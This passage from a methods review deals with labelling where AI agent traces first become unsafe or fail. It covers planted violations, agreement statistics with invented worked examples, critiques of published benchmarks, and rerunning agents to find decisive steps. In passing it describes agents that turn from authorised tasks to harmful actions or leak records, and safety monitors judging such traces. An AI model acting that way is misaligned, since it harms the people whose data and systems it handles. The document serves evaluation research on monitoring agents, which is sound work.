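Some evidence suggests that generated traces resemble real ones. Three graduate students rated sampled ATBench traces 4.09 out of 5 for realism on average. Training a small model on 2,000 other traces from the same generator raised its accuracy on R-Judge, a safety benchmark of real agent records, from 81.0% to 87.6%. These results are encouraging for verdicts on whole traces, but they don't show that the unsafe step begins as it would in a real run. Wang and colleagues note that text generation cannot fully reproduce unpredictable environments and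 changing tool results.

### What human reviewers should check

A reviewer who knows the planted position may simply confirm it, much like an annotator who has seen a model's suggestion. At least some reviewers should receive the trace, the rules and the definition, but not the position, and mark the first unsafe step themselves. If two people do this for the same traces, the team can compare their answers with each other and with the planted position.

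If a reviewer marks a step before the planted one, the trace may contain an unplanned violation, or an early warning that the definition should have addressed. The team can repair the trace, move the label or drop the trace, but shouldn't keep the label where it was just because that was the plan. If the trace has a matched safe version, reviewers should check that too, because any violation in the shared steps is also in the unsafe trace. If a reviewer marks a step after the planted one, the planted action may have been only preparation.

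The team could test whether a planted step is too conspicuous by giving some readers the traces without the safety rules and asking which step looks out of place. This works best for violations that depend on a particular rule, such as a limit on who may receive a file, because readers would pick an obviously dangerous step, such as deleting a database, even if it were written naturally. If readers often pick the planted step without knowing the rule, a monitor could also learn to find it from cues such as awkward wording.

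The review form should ask separately about the unsafe step's position, the type of failure and realism. Annotators disagreed on 331 HINTBench candidates, and separate answers would have let Wang and colleagues count how many of those disputes were about the unsafe step.

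## How to measure agreement about a step's position

Two people who review the same trace can disagree about whether it is unsafe, where it became unsafe and what kind of violation occurred. Each question needs its own agreement figure. Agreement about position is the hardest to measure, because two step numbers can be compared both by whether they match and by how far apart they are, and because traces differ in length.

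### Verdict, position and type

The verdict on a trace is either safe or unsafe. When one of these is rare, annotators can agree on a high percentage of verdicts by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, gives an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Two people who assign labels at random in those proportions agree 90.5% of the time. If 95% of traces are safe, 90% agreement on the verdict is therefore slightly worse than chance.

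An annotator marks a position only after deciding that a trace is unsafe. Suppose two annotators review 100 traces. They agree that 60 are safe and 25 are unsafe, and they disagree about the other 15. They mark the same step in 15 of the 25 traces they both call unsafe, so their agreement on position is 60% over those 25. It is 75% over all 100 traces if a shared verdict of "safe" counts as agreement.

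A study should report both figures. The 75% comes mostly from safe traces, so the designers could raise it by adding easy ones. The 60% excludes the 15 traces where one annotator marked a step and the other marked none, and these are probably among the least clear. If the annotators had disagreed about more verdicts, the 60% might have been higher, because more of the hard traces would have been excluded.

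Comparing the types that two annotators assign is useful only when both are describing the same event. In the invented trace with the two Danas, one annotator might mark step 4 because the recipient was unconfirmed, while another marks step 7 because records were leaked. Their types differ because they chose different events. A study should therefore calculate type agreement only from traces where both annotators marked the same step, and report the number of those traces with the result.

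### Exact agreement, near agreement and distance

In the following invented example, annotators A and B both call ten traces unsafe. Each trace has 20 steps.

| Trace | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mark | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 15 | 9 | 18 |
| B's mark | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Distance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

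Exact agreement is the share of traces with a distance of 0, which here is six out of ten, or 60%. Within-*k* agreement is the share with a distance of at most *k*, which here is 80% within one step and 90% within three. The mean distance is the sum of the distances divided by the number of traces, which here is 14/10 = 1.4 steps.

Trace 8 supplies ten of those 14 steps. Without it, the mean distance falls to 0.44. The annotators were close on nine traces and far apart on trace 8, but a reader who saw only the mean of 1.4 might think they were usually about a step apart. The median distance is 0 with or without trace 8, so it doesn't reveal the disagreement there. The full list of distances is more informative than either average, and somebody should reread trace 8. Perhaps B marked a plan at step 5 and A marked the action that carried it out at step 15.

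The direction of the differences matters too. If B always marked the step after A's, exact agreement would be 0% and within-one agreement would be 100%. Such a regular pattern usually has a simple cause, such as one annotator counting from 0.

### Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa

Annotators sometimes choose the same step by luck. Chance-corrected coefficients compare the observed agreement *A*ₒ with the agreement *A*ₑ that chance would produce:

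κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Cohen's kappa estimates chance from each annotator's own habits. For every step number, it multiplies the share of traces on which A used that number by the share on which B used it, then adds up the products. A marked step 7 twice and B marked it once, which gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Step 5 gives another 0.02, and steps 3, 4, 9 and 10 give 0.01 each. The total is 0.08, so

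κ = (0.60 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) = 0.57.

Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all annotators' marks pooled together, which here gives a chance agreement of 0.10 and a kappa of 0.56. It also works for more than two annotators, because it counts agreeing pairs. If three people mark steps 5, 5 and 9, only one of the three pairs agrees, even though a majority chose step 5.

Cohen's kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement. If B had marked step 14 in trace 8 instead of step 5, one step from A's mark, kappa would still round to 0.57. Removing the trace raises kappa to 0.64.

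### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements, and the researcher chooses how much each one counts. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the average difference between two marks on the same trace. *D*ₑ is the average difference between any two marks in the dataset.

Counting every disagreement as 1 treats step numbers as categories and gives an alpha of 0.58, close to kappa. Using the squared distance between steps gives a *D*ₒ of 106/10 = 10.6 and a *D*ₑ of about 41.8, so alpha is 0.75. Trace 8 accounts for 100 of the 106 squared units, and without it alpha rises to 0.98. Using the plain distance in steps gives an alpha of 0.73 with trace 8 and 0.91 without it.

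| Measure | All ten traces | Without trace 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% | 67% |
| Within one step | 80% | 89% |
| Within three steps | 90% | 100% |
| Mean distance | 1.4 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Alpha, categories | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Alpha, distance in steps | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Alpha, squared distance | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Alpha also depends on how widely the marks are spread. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) shows that the squared-distance version estimates the share of total variation that comes from differences between items rather than between annotators. In the example, the annotators marked trace 10 at steps 17 and 18, only one step apart, but removing that trace lowers alpha from 0.75 to 0.55 because those marks account for much of the spread between traces.

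Verbal grades of agreement are therefore unreliable. On a widely used scale that Hughes reprints with a warning, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are "moderate", 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", and anything higher "near-perfect". The same annotators' agreement is moderate by Cohen's kappa, substantial by squared-distance alpha, and near-perfect when one trace is removed.

Alpha can be calculated with missing labels, but the result can be misleading here. A trace with only one marked position drops out of the calculation because there is no second position to compare it with. If a researcher enters "safe" as a missing position, the software calculates agreement only over traces that at least two annotators called unsafe.

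### Why pooled step numbers miscount chance

Kappa was designed for categories that mean the same thing in every item, such as "question" and "statement", but step 5 may be a file search in one trace and an email in another. Artstein and Poesio describe a similar difficulty in labeling what a pronoun refers to, because no fixed set of labels fits texts that mention different things.

Pooled kappa can overstate agreement when traces differ in length. Suppose half the traces have five steps and half have 95, and two annotators guess at random within each trace. On average, they agree exactly on 20% of the short traces and about 1% of the long ones, or 10.5% overall. But pooled kappa calculates chance agreement from the marks on all traces together, which gives only 5.8% on average. Kappa is therefore about 0.05, when it should be 0 for random guessing.

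Alpha with squared distances is much more misleading. Random guesses average step 3 in the short traces and step 48 in the long ones, so guesses on the same trace are much closer together than guesses on different traces. With many such traces, random guessing would produce an alpha of about 0.57. Replacing each step number with its position as a fraction of the trace length removes most of this effect.

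When traces are long and the marks are scattered, pooled kappa corrects for almost no chance agreement, so it is close to raw agreement. For human labels of failed customer-service runs, Qi and colleagues report 91.2% pairwise agreement and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. For coding runs, they report 66.7% and 0.674. These two figures cannot both come from the same calculation, because chance-corrected agreement is always below raw agreement unless agreement is perfect.

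### How trace length, clustering and step size change the figures

Researchers can calculate the chance level for near agreement directly. If two people each pick one of *n* steps at random, the probability that they land within *k* steps of each other is

[*n*(2*k* + 1) − *k*(*k* + 1)] / *n*².

For a trace of 20 steps, this gives chance agreement of 5% on the exact step, 14.5% within one step and 32% within three. Chance agreement within three steps is 92% for a trace of five steps and 7% for one of 100. Calculating it from the average trace length can be misleading. In the mixture of five-step and 95-step traces, chance agreement within three steps is 50%, but a calculation from the average length of 50 steps gives 14%.

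Guesses are rarely spread evenly across a trace, though. If onsets in a set of 20-step traces always fall between steps 8 and 12, and annotators have noticed this, two of them could guess at random within that range without reading the traces and be within three steps of each other 92% of the time. A benchmark that plants every failure at about the same point could easily produce this kind of clustering.

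A better estimate of chance uses the positions that annotators chose. One method is to shuffle B's marks among the traces many times and recalculate the agreement each time. Across all possible shuffles of the ten-trace example, exact agreement averages 8%, agreement within one step averages 20%, and agreement within three steps averages 43%. The average distance is 5.0 steps. The kappa formula gives a corrected within-one agreement of (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75 and a corrected within-three agreement of 0.82. If traces differ in length, the researcher should convert marks to fractions of the trace before shuffling and convert them back to steps afterwards.

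Simulation is also a useful check on a coefficient that is meant to correct for chance. In *Developing a Guideline for the Labovian-Structural Analysis of Oral Narratives in Japanese* (2026), people divided spoken stories into clauses. The researchers compared random divisions that had as many boundaries as the human ones, using a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses. The random divisions scored 0.30, so 0.30 was a more realistic baseline than 0.

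How a researcher divides the log into steps also affects the results. Suppose the researcher in the ten-trace example merges steps 1 and 2, steps 3 and 4, and so on. The marks at steps 7 and 8 in trace 3 then fall in the same step, as do the marks at steps 17 and 18 in trace 10. Exact agreement rises from 60% to 80%, although neither annotator has changed their mind. If the researcher instead splits every step in two, and each annotator marks the first half of the step they chose before, within-one agreement falls from 80% to 60% and the mean distance doubles to 2.8. Squared-distance alpha stays the same under this split because observed and expected disagreement grow by the same factor. Figures from benchmarks with different step sizes are therefore not directly comparable, even at the same tolerance.

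### What research on text boundaries adds

The first unsafe step is a boundary between the safe part of a trace and the rest. Linguists have a similar problem when they ask people to mark where a text changes topic, because annotators tend to agree about the main segments but place the boundaries slightly differently.

Fournier and Inkpen (2012), in *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement*, separate near misses from full misses by counting the edits needed to turn one annotator's boundaries into the other's. Moving a boundary to a neighbouring position counts as one edit. If the boundaries are further apart, the change counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Researchers can widen the range that counts as a near miss. The similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of edits to possible boundaries.

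This works poorly when each annotator places only one mark in a long trace. A 20-step trace has 19 possible boundaries, so the ten-step disagreement in trace 8 still scores 1 − 2/19, or 0.89. The ten traces together score 0.97 with or without Fournier and Inkpen's chance correction. Counting steps instead of traces also makes agreement look high. A and B agree on whether a step is the first unsafe one for 192 of the 200 steps in the example, or 96%, but they chose the same first unsafe step in only 60% of traces.

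A later measure, boundary similarity, avoids this by giving a score of 0 when every boundary is a full miss. *Automatically Segmenting Oral History Transcripts* (2015) used it to compare human annotators of interviews, and counted boundaries up to eight sentences apart as near misses because the average answer was eight sentences long. Agent researchers could likewise base *k* on the typical length of a subtask, and should choose it before they see the agreement figures.

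When each trace has only one mark, plain distances are easier to interpret than these scores. Boundary measures are more useful when annotators mark several violations, because they show which marks match, which nearly match and which have no counterpart.

Intervals need a different measure. Artstein and Poesio describe a version of alpha for marked stretches of text that sums the squared lengths of the parts that do not overlap. If A marks steps 3 to 5 and B marks steps 4 to 7, they differ by one step at the start and two at the end, so the disagreement is 1² + 2² = 5. This measure suits failures that last several steps, such as a repeated action. It is less suited to intervals that express uncertainty about a single onset, because two annotators could give ranges of different widths and both be right.

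For sets of steps, the same survey describes a scale on which identical sets differ by 0, a set and its subset by 1/3, partly overlapping sets by 2/3 and sets with nothing in common by 1. If A marks steps 7 and 23 and B marks only step 7, their difference is 1/3. But if B marks steps 8 and 24, the difference is 1, even though each of B's marks is only one step from one of A's. A team that uses this scale should first match marks that plausibly refer to the same event.

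### What a study should report

A reader should be able to tell what the annotators agreed about and how much of it chance could explain. For positions, a study should give:

- the definition of the first unsafe step, the step numbering, and whether people or models supplied the labels;
- how many traces at least two annotators labelled independently, and how many each of them called unsafe;
- exact agreement over all traces and over those that both annotators call unsafe;
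- within-*k* agreement for a *k* chosen in advance, with the list or distribution of distances;
- the chance level for those same traces, allowing for their lengths and the usual positions of the marks;
- the exact name of any coefficient and, for alpha, its distance function.

Agreement figures should come from the labels people gave before any discussion, and should include traces the team later removed. Qi and colleagues annotated 110 coding runs but calculated agreement only on the 86 where at least two of three people chose the same step. Including the other 24, where no two people agreed, would lower pairwise agreement from 66.7% to about 52%.

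The distance function matters just as much. In the ten-trace example, changing only the function moves alpha from 0.58 to 0.75. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha of 0.64 for people's step labels on failed tasks, but doesn't name the function or give the number of traces that more than one person labelled.

Every figure also needs an uncertainty interval, especially since teams often check agreement on a small sample. For six exact matches in ten traces, a standard 95% interval runs from 31% to 83%. For 120 matches in 200 traces, it runs from 53% to 67%. For other measures, a common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing traces and recalculates the figure. The researcher should draw whole traces, keeping all the marks on each trace together. If several traces come from the same task, drawing whole tasks is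 safer because those traces may be similarly difficult.

Confidence intervals for alpha need more care. In Hughes's simulations in *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a paper on software for calculating the coefficient, 95% intervals from a commonly recommended bootstrap contained the true value only 74% of the time. Hughes recommends a method based on the jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the result changes. An ordinary jackknife on the ten traces gives squared-distance alpha a standard error of about 0.30. The resulting 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to the maximum of 1, so ten traces are too few to tell whether these annotators agree well or hardly at all.

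## Agreement reported in practice and ways of settling disagreement

Published figures for agreement about the step vary widely. Qi and colleagues report that pairs of annotators chose the same step in failed customer-service runs 91.2% of the time. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that pairs agreed only 40.3% of the time on much longer runs from a mix of tasks. (The lead author is a different Zhang from the one behind *Who&When*.) Both figures concern task failure and come from human labels. The gap reflects differences in the tasks, in what the annotators saw and in which runs the researchers counted.

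### Human agreement about failed tasks

The LongRCA Bench figures are the most informative because they include the distances between labels. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science read failed runs averaging 156 steps. For each run they named the responsible role and the root-cause step, the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the system never repaired. At least two students labelled each of 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The two labels named the same step in 40.3% of pairs, far above the 0.6% expected from random guessing in a run of 156 steps. But counting labels up to five steps apart as a match raises agreement only to 50.3%, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart.

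The students tended to find either the same mistake or quite different ones. When two students named the same role, they chose the same step in 59.0% of cases. When they named different roles, they chose the same step in 3.8% of cases, and their choices were a median of 42 steps apart. Allowing a tolerance of a few steps resolves few of these disagreements, because they are about which mistake ruined the run.

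The table also includes figures from several other studies of task failure. One, *Failure as a Process* (2026), covers command-line coding agents. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and let its MP-Bench annotators mark as many steps as they liked.

| Study | Who labelled | What they labelled | Agreement | When the team calculated it | Runs removed |
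|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Three people who build and debug multi-agent systems | Responsible agent and the step at which failure became inevitable, in 220 runs | Alpha 0.72 (agent), 0.64 (step) | After the first round, before discussion | None reported |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | Three trained annotators per run | Critical step in 400 runs | 91.2% of pairs, Fleiss' kappa 0.91 | On individual labels, made with model suggestions in view | None reported |
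| Qi and colleagues, coding | Three trained annotators per run | Critical step in 110 runs | 66.7% of pairs, Fleiss' kappa 0.674 | On individual labels, for retained runs only | 24 on which no two people agreed |
| Li and colleagues | The researchers themselves | Step critical to the failure | Cohen's kappa 0.73 | On a random 15% of runs that two people labelled | None reported |
| *Failure as a Process* | Two people per run, after a draft by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several labels for how each of 1,184 failures began and developed | Cohen's kappa 0.78 to 0.94 | On the two annotators' labels | None reported |
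| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 22 graduate students | Responsible role and root-cause step | 66.1% of pairs (role), 40.3% (step) | Before experts settled disagreements | 60 of 1,200, for ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence |
| In and colleagues | Three experts hired through a freelancing site | Every step that helped cause the failure, in 289 runs | All three marked 16.2% of the marked steps | Before combining the labels | None reported |

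Some studies report no figure for agreement on the step. One person produced the human labels in the rerun study by Shen and colleagues. Hu and colleagues had a second person label 30% of the runs of three agents, but they report agreement only on whether each run completed its task, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88.

Ranking the studies by these figures would be a mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, both annotators began with the same model draft, and all three of Qi and colleagues' annotators saw the same three suggestions. People who accept the same suggestion agree even if it is wrong, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for people working without help.

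The definitions also differ. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 10, and a checking agent wrongly approves it at step 12. Zhang, Feng and colleagues would label step 10, which introduced the error. Chen and colleagues would label step 12, because the system could still have recovered until the checker failed. High agreement under one definition therefore does not show that people would agree under the other.

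Some disagreement may also come from incomplete logs, with annotators making different guesses about the missing information rather than holding different opinions. Chen and colleagues re-examined the 184 cases in Who&When, whose logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They concluded that in at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably identify the source of the failure from those logs.

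### Steps that only one annotator marked

The MP-Bench figures seem to show the most disagreement. The three experts worked alone, with no guidance on which strategy the agents should have followed. For every step they marked, they gave a reason and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one.

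Counting steps in this way makes agreement look lower than counting marks would, because a step that all three experts marked counts once instead of three times. About 35% of the marks were on steps that no other expert had marked. If one expert marked a step, there was roughly a 48% chance that a given colleague had marked it too.

These percentages also don't measure disagreement about the first unsafe step. Suppose one annotator marks step 5, another marks steps 5 and 9, and a third marks steps 5, 9 and 14. They agree that step 5 is the first unsafe step, even though it is the only one of the three steps that all of them marked.

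### Agreement about the exact onset in safety data

Few safety datasets report how often people agree on the exact first unsafe step, and more often they report agreement on a different judgment. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people labeled 216 runs by computer-using agents as safe, unsafe or failed to execute, and agreed on 210 (97.2%). For *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts flagged the harmful tool calls in multi-step tasks. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, but people can agree on most flags and still disagree about the earliest one.

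*ATBench* compared three annotators' labels with the final labels for 50 unsafe traces. The annotators did not mark steps. On average, they matched 84.7% of the final labels for the source of the risk and 84.7% of those for the harm, but only 67.3% of those for how the agent failed.

Datasets with onset labels often have no figure for human agreement. Gu and colleagues used a model to place the labels, so there were no human annotators to compare. Lin and colleagues had two people independently review each suggested label, but they report no agreement rate in their account of the procedure. HINTBench's kappa of 0.54 measures agreement on whether to accept or reject whole traces. The study of planted drift compared the planted step with a model's answer.

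*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, reporting a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the step at which a coding agent turns from its authorised task to something harmful. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the traces in pairs, one faithful to the task and one with a violation planted at a particular step. Four people with backgrounds in security engineering reviewed every trace, and a senior colleague resolved disagreements. The researchers regenerated any trace that failed the review.

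This agreement is high, but several parts of the design make it easier to achieve. The traces average 12.7 steps, and each violation starts with one planned action. Traces that fail the review are regenerated, which replaces unclear cases with clearer ones. If the reviewers knew the planned step, part of their agreement would be agreement with the plan. A violation occurs in 1,386 of the 9,429 traces, so the kappa is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes the safe traces. The result suggests that people can agree closely about where a planted violation starts in a short trace, but it is weaker evidence about real runs.

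Agreement was far lower in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026). Three annotators used the same rubric to decide at which of 56 agent actions someone should step in. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was flagged by all three. Two of them agreed on 48 actions (86%), but mostly on not stepping in, and their kappa was only 0.35. The other two pairs had kappas of 0.09 and −0.18, the latter worse than chance.

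These estimates are rough because the sample is small. The possible interventions were to pause the agent, make it reflect or ask for clarification, so an annotator could flag an action that was not unsafe. Even so, a monitor has to make the same kind of decision, and these annotators disagreed about it despite sharing a rubric.

### How removing unclear runs raises agreement

No two annotators agreed on any of the 24 coding runs that Qi and colleagues removed, so adding these to the 86 retained runs lowers pairwise agreement from 66.7% to 52.1% (66.7% × 86/110). Pairwise agreement on a run is 100% when all three annotators agree and 33.3% when only two do, so an average of 66.7% means that all three agreed on half of the 86 retained runs. Of the original 110 runs, all three agreed on 43, only two agreed on 43, and no two agreed on 24. Kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, so over all 110 runs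 it would be at most 0.52, compared with the published 0.674.

Removing traces in this way would create apparent agreement even if the annotators were guessing. Suppose three annotators each pick a step at random in many 20-step traces. Any two of them match 5% of the time. If the researchers keep only the traces on which at least two annotators match, they keep about 14.5% of the traces, and pairwise agreement on those is 34%.

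In Qi and colleagues' study, the majority vote gave a usable label for the step in 86 of 110 coding runs, or 78.2%. They report in their main text that the vote gave usable labels for 91.9% of coding runs, but according to their appendix, that figure covers only labels for the category of error in the 86 retained runs.

The agreement figure for LongRCA Bench may also be somewhat high. All 294 runs with more than one annotator have a final label, so the figure appears to leave out the 60 removed runs. If two annotators disagreed on each of those runs, including them would lower exact agreement from 40.3% to about 34%.

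Removing unclear cases can still be the right choice for a benchmark, because it needs a label to score a model against. A reasonable compromise is to exclude such traces only from the timing scores, as Lin and colleagues do. Gu and colleagues do the same when their labelling model finds no support for a trace's original verdict.

Model judges can also leave cases undecided. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stops agent traces at risky moments and has a panel of language models judge what the tested agent does next. The judges choose among four levels of risk recognition and six types of action, so they can split without a majority. The headline results exclude those outputs, so they describe the behaviour that the judges found easier to classify.

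In all these cases, readers need to know how many items the researchers removed and why. The reported agreement between annotators should include the removed items, since annotators disagreed most on those.

### Discussion, votes and further judges

Suppose three annotators label the invented trace with the two Danas. If one marks step 3 and the other two mark step 5, a majority vote makes step 5 the label. If they mark steps 3, 5 and 7, there is no majority, and the team has to drop the trace or settle the disagreement another way.

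Chen and colleagues settle doubtful cases by discussion, and a label becomes final only when all three annotators accept it. In a discussion, unlike a vote, an annotator can point out a log entry that the others missed, but people may give way to a more confident colleague. Agreement after discussion is 100% by design, so only first-round agreement measures how clear the labels were. A case is discussed only if someone has doubts about it, so Chen and colleagues, like the Who&When team, had annotators check one another's labels in a third round.

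A majority vote, as used by Qi and colleagues, keeps the judgments independent and takes little time, but it does not account for the reasons behind the marks. If one annotator notices that a public link works only for employees and the other two miss this, they outvote the annotator who was right. A vote on exact steps also leaves out the distance between marks. Marks at steps 5, 6 and 20 count as a three-way split, although those at 5 and 6 are adjacent and may refer to the same mistake.

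Some teams bring in additional judges to settle disagreements. Hu and colleagues use a third annotator, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues use two experts who read the original task, the full log and the annotators' written reasons. A judge can choose a label even when all the annotators disagree, but the label is then the opinion of only one or two people.

A judge can settle disagreements only on runs that at least two people have annotated. In the main part of the LongRCA Bench work, 747 of 1,041 runs had only one annotator. If those runs were as difficult as the others, a second student would have chosen a different step in about 450 of them. The team re-examined every run it kept, but checking an existing label does not replace a second independent one.

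The strictest rule is to count a step as an error only when all annotators agree that it is one. Qi and colleagues used this rule in their pilot study, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.538, so it must have discarded a good number of steps that one or two students considered wrong. The rule helps prevent correct steps from being labelled as errors, but a real error is discarded if even one inattentive annotator misses it.

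The rule for settling disagreement can change a dataset a great deal. Requiring unanimity would keep 16.2% of the steps that at least one MP-Bench expert marked, and a majority vote would keep 44.0%. Instead, In and colleagues keep every marked step and rank the steps by how many experts marked them.

### An audit of settled labels

Labels can still be wrong after several rounds of checking. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators mark errors in 148 successful and failed agent runs, then carried out four rounds of verification. Most of the errors concern how the agent carried out its task, not safety. The annotators attached each error to a span, one unit of the log, such as a model call or a tool call.

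Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement from how few spans the reviewers changed. In a sample of 63 runs, reviewers changed 5.63% of spans in coding runs and 5.31% in research runs. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, so these figures do not measure how often two people working independently would find the same errors.

The percentages also include the many spans without errors. Reviewers changed about 62 of 1,141 spans, and 29% of spans in the whole dataset contain an error. If the sample had the same share of spans with errors, and reviewers changed only those spans, they changed nearly one in five of them.

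*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) later found several problems with the labels. In one run, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators attached the error to the tool call for two of these calls, but to the model output that had produced the arguments for two later ones.

This inconsistency shows how people can agree about a mistake and still record different positions. The guideline has to specify whether annotators mark an error where the agent made it or where it took effect. Teams can avoid this problem by treating a thought, its action and the result as one step, because both positions then have the same step number.

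Madvil and colleagues also found overlapping error categories. One agent skipped a search it had planned and answered from memory, and the annotators recorded this both as deviating from the goal and as failing to follow instructions. Such overlaps distort counts of error types but do not change which step is marked.

Their most worrying example is a label that the trace contradicts. An annotator wrote that an agent had wasted resources by repeating the same search with an empty query. The agent had run two different searches, neither of them empty. The first was too specific, an error message suggested a broader one, and the agent sensibly responded with a second search, which succeeded. Four rounds of verification had not corrected the label.

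Madvil and colleagues give examples but no error rate, so it is unclear how common these problems are. They work for the company Deepchecks and tested its evaluation system on TRAIL. The system scored better than the others they compared, so they were at least not trying to excuse a poor result.

### One label or several

The best argument for a single settled label is that many disagreements are mistakes, which someone can correct by going back to the trace. A training method or a timing score also usually needs one position. Results from LongRCA Bench somewhat support this argument. The students first labelled 100 runs as practice, which helped the team improve how they searched long logs and recorded evidence, while the definition and decision rules stayed the same. Exact agreement rose from 24.7% in the practice round to 40.3% in the main work. The two rounds used different runs, so practice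 may not explain the whole increase. Still, better searching should not have reduced the early disagreement if all of it had come from different views of what caused a failure.

A single label per run can also be enough to choose between methods. Zhang, Feng and colleagues scored six automatic methods on the 294 runs that had several annotators. They repeated the scoring 10,000 times, each time using the label of one randomly chosen annotator per run. The same method was best at identifying the exact step in every repetition.

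Experts can have different but reasonable ideas about how the agents should have worked, which is why In and colleagues argue for several labels. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, so the two will blame different steps. A benchmark with one label then marks a model wrong for an answer that a competent expert also gave.

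The MP-Bench figures are consistent with this argument but do not establish it. An expert who marks every small slip and one who marks carelessly will both produce many marks that nobody else shares. The experts did not respond to one another's reasons, so the figures do not separate reasonable alternatives from mistakes. GPT-5.1 also gave different answers when sampled several times, which In and colleagues take as further evidence that failures have several valid explanations. But random sampling produces different answers whether or not they are all valid.

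The coding runs labelled for Qi and colleagues are better evidence for using several labels per run. The annotators had training, a definition that asked for a single step, details of the failed tests and the same model suggestions, all of which should have increased agreement. They still chose three different steps on 24 of 110 runs. At least two annotators agreed on each of the 400 customer-service runs, and the pairwise figure implies that all three agreed on about 347. Using a single label therefore loses little information in the customer-service runs, but it would hide a great deal of disagreement in the coding runs.

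Researchers could test how much of the disagreement is reasonable by showing annotators one another's reasons and asking whether they would change their marks. If an annotator withdraws a mark after seeing a log entry they had missed, the mark was a mistake. If both annotators understand each other's reasons and still keep their own marks, the dataset should probably keep both. Teams that settle labels by discussion already do most of this work, and could publish their labels from before and after the discussion.

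In safety data, the reason for each remaining label matters as much as the step number. In the invented trace, the labels at steps 5 and 7 reflect different readings of the company's rule on sending records. If a dataset records both readings, a company can score its monitor against the one that matches its own policy.

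## Checking labels by rerunning the agent

Annotators can agree on a step that made almost no difference to how the run ended. In a study by Shen and colleagues, a coding agent spent 100 steps failing to fix a bug in Seaborn, a plotting library. A human annotator and two language models each marked step 96 as the agent's first mistake. But when the researchers restarted the agent from different points in the run, it rarely succeeded from step 30 or later. Step 96 may well contain a mistake, but avoiding it would have come far too late to save the run.

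Rerunning the agent tests a label against what the agent does next rather than against another reader's opinion. So far, researchers have used this method mainly to study task failures, not safety violations.

### Estimating the chance of success at each step

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent that restarts from the same point can succeed once and fail the next time. Shen and colleagues use this to estimate how good the agent's prospects were at each point in a failed run:

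1. They open a fresh copy of the software environment and repeat the agent's recorded commands up to step *t*. After each command, they check that the output and the changed files match the record. If they don't match, the run is dropped.
2. They give the agent its own messages up to that step, add nothing, and let it continue with the steps it has left.
3. The task's own tests show whether this continuation succeeded.
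4. They repeat this many times from the same step, then do the same at other steps.

Let *h*ₜ be the prefix after step *t*, *B* the total number of steps allowed, and *Y* = 1 a success. The prefix value is the chance of success from that point:

*V*(*h*ₜ) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *h*ₜ, with *B* − *t* steps left).

Before the first step, this is the agent's usual success rate on the task. The drop at step *t* is

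Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ),

and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop:

*t*\* = arg max Δₜ.

The decisive error in the Who&When dataset has a similar name but differs from this because it depends on what would happen if someone corrected the mistake.

The point of no return is the earliest step after which the chance of success stays low:

*t*ₚₙᵣ = min { *t* : *U*(*h*ₛ) ≤ 0.15 for every *s* ≥ *t* },

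where *U* is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the prefix value. If 24 continuations all fail, *U* is 0.10 and the step qualifies. If one of them succeeds, *U* is 0.19 and it doesn't. "No return" therefore means a chance of at most 15%, not zero.

Shen and colleagues also measure how concentrated the loss is by dividing the largest drop by the sum of all the drops. They call a failure a "cliff" if one step accounts for at least half of the loss and "erosion" otherwise.

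The following success rates are invented. Both runs fail after eight steps.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

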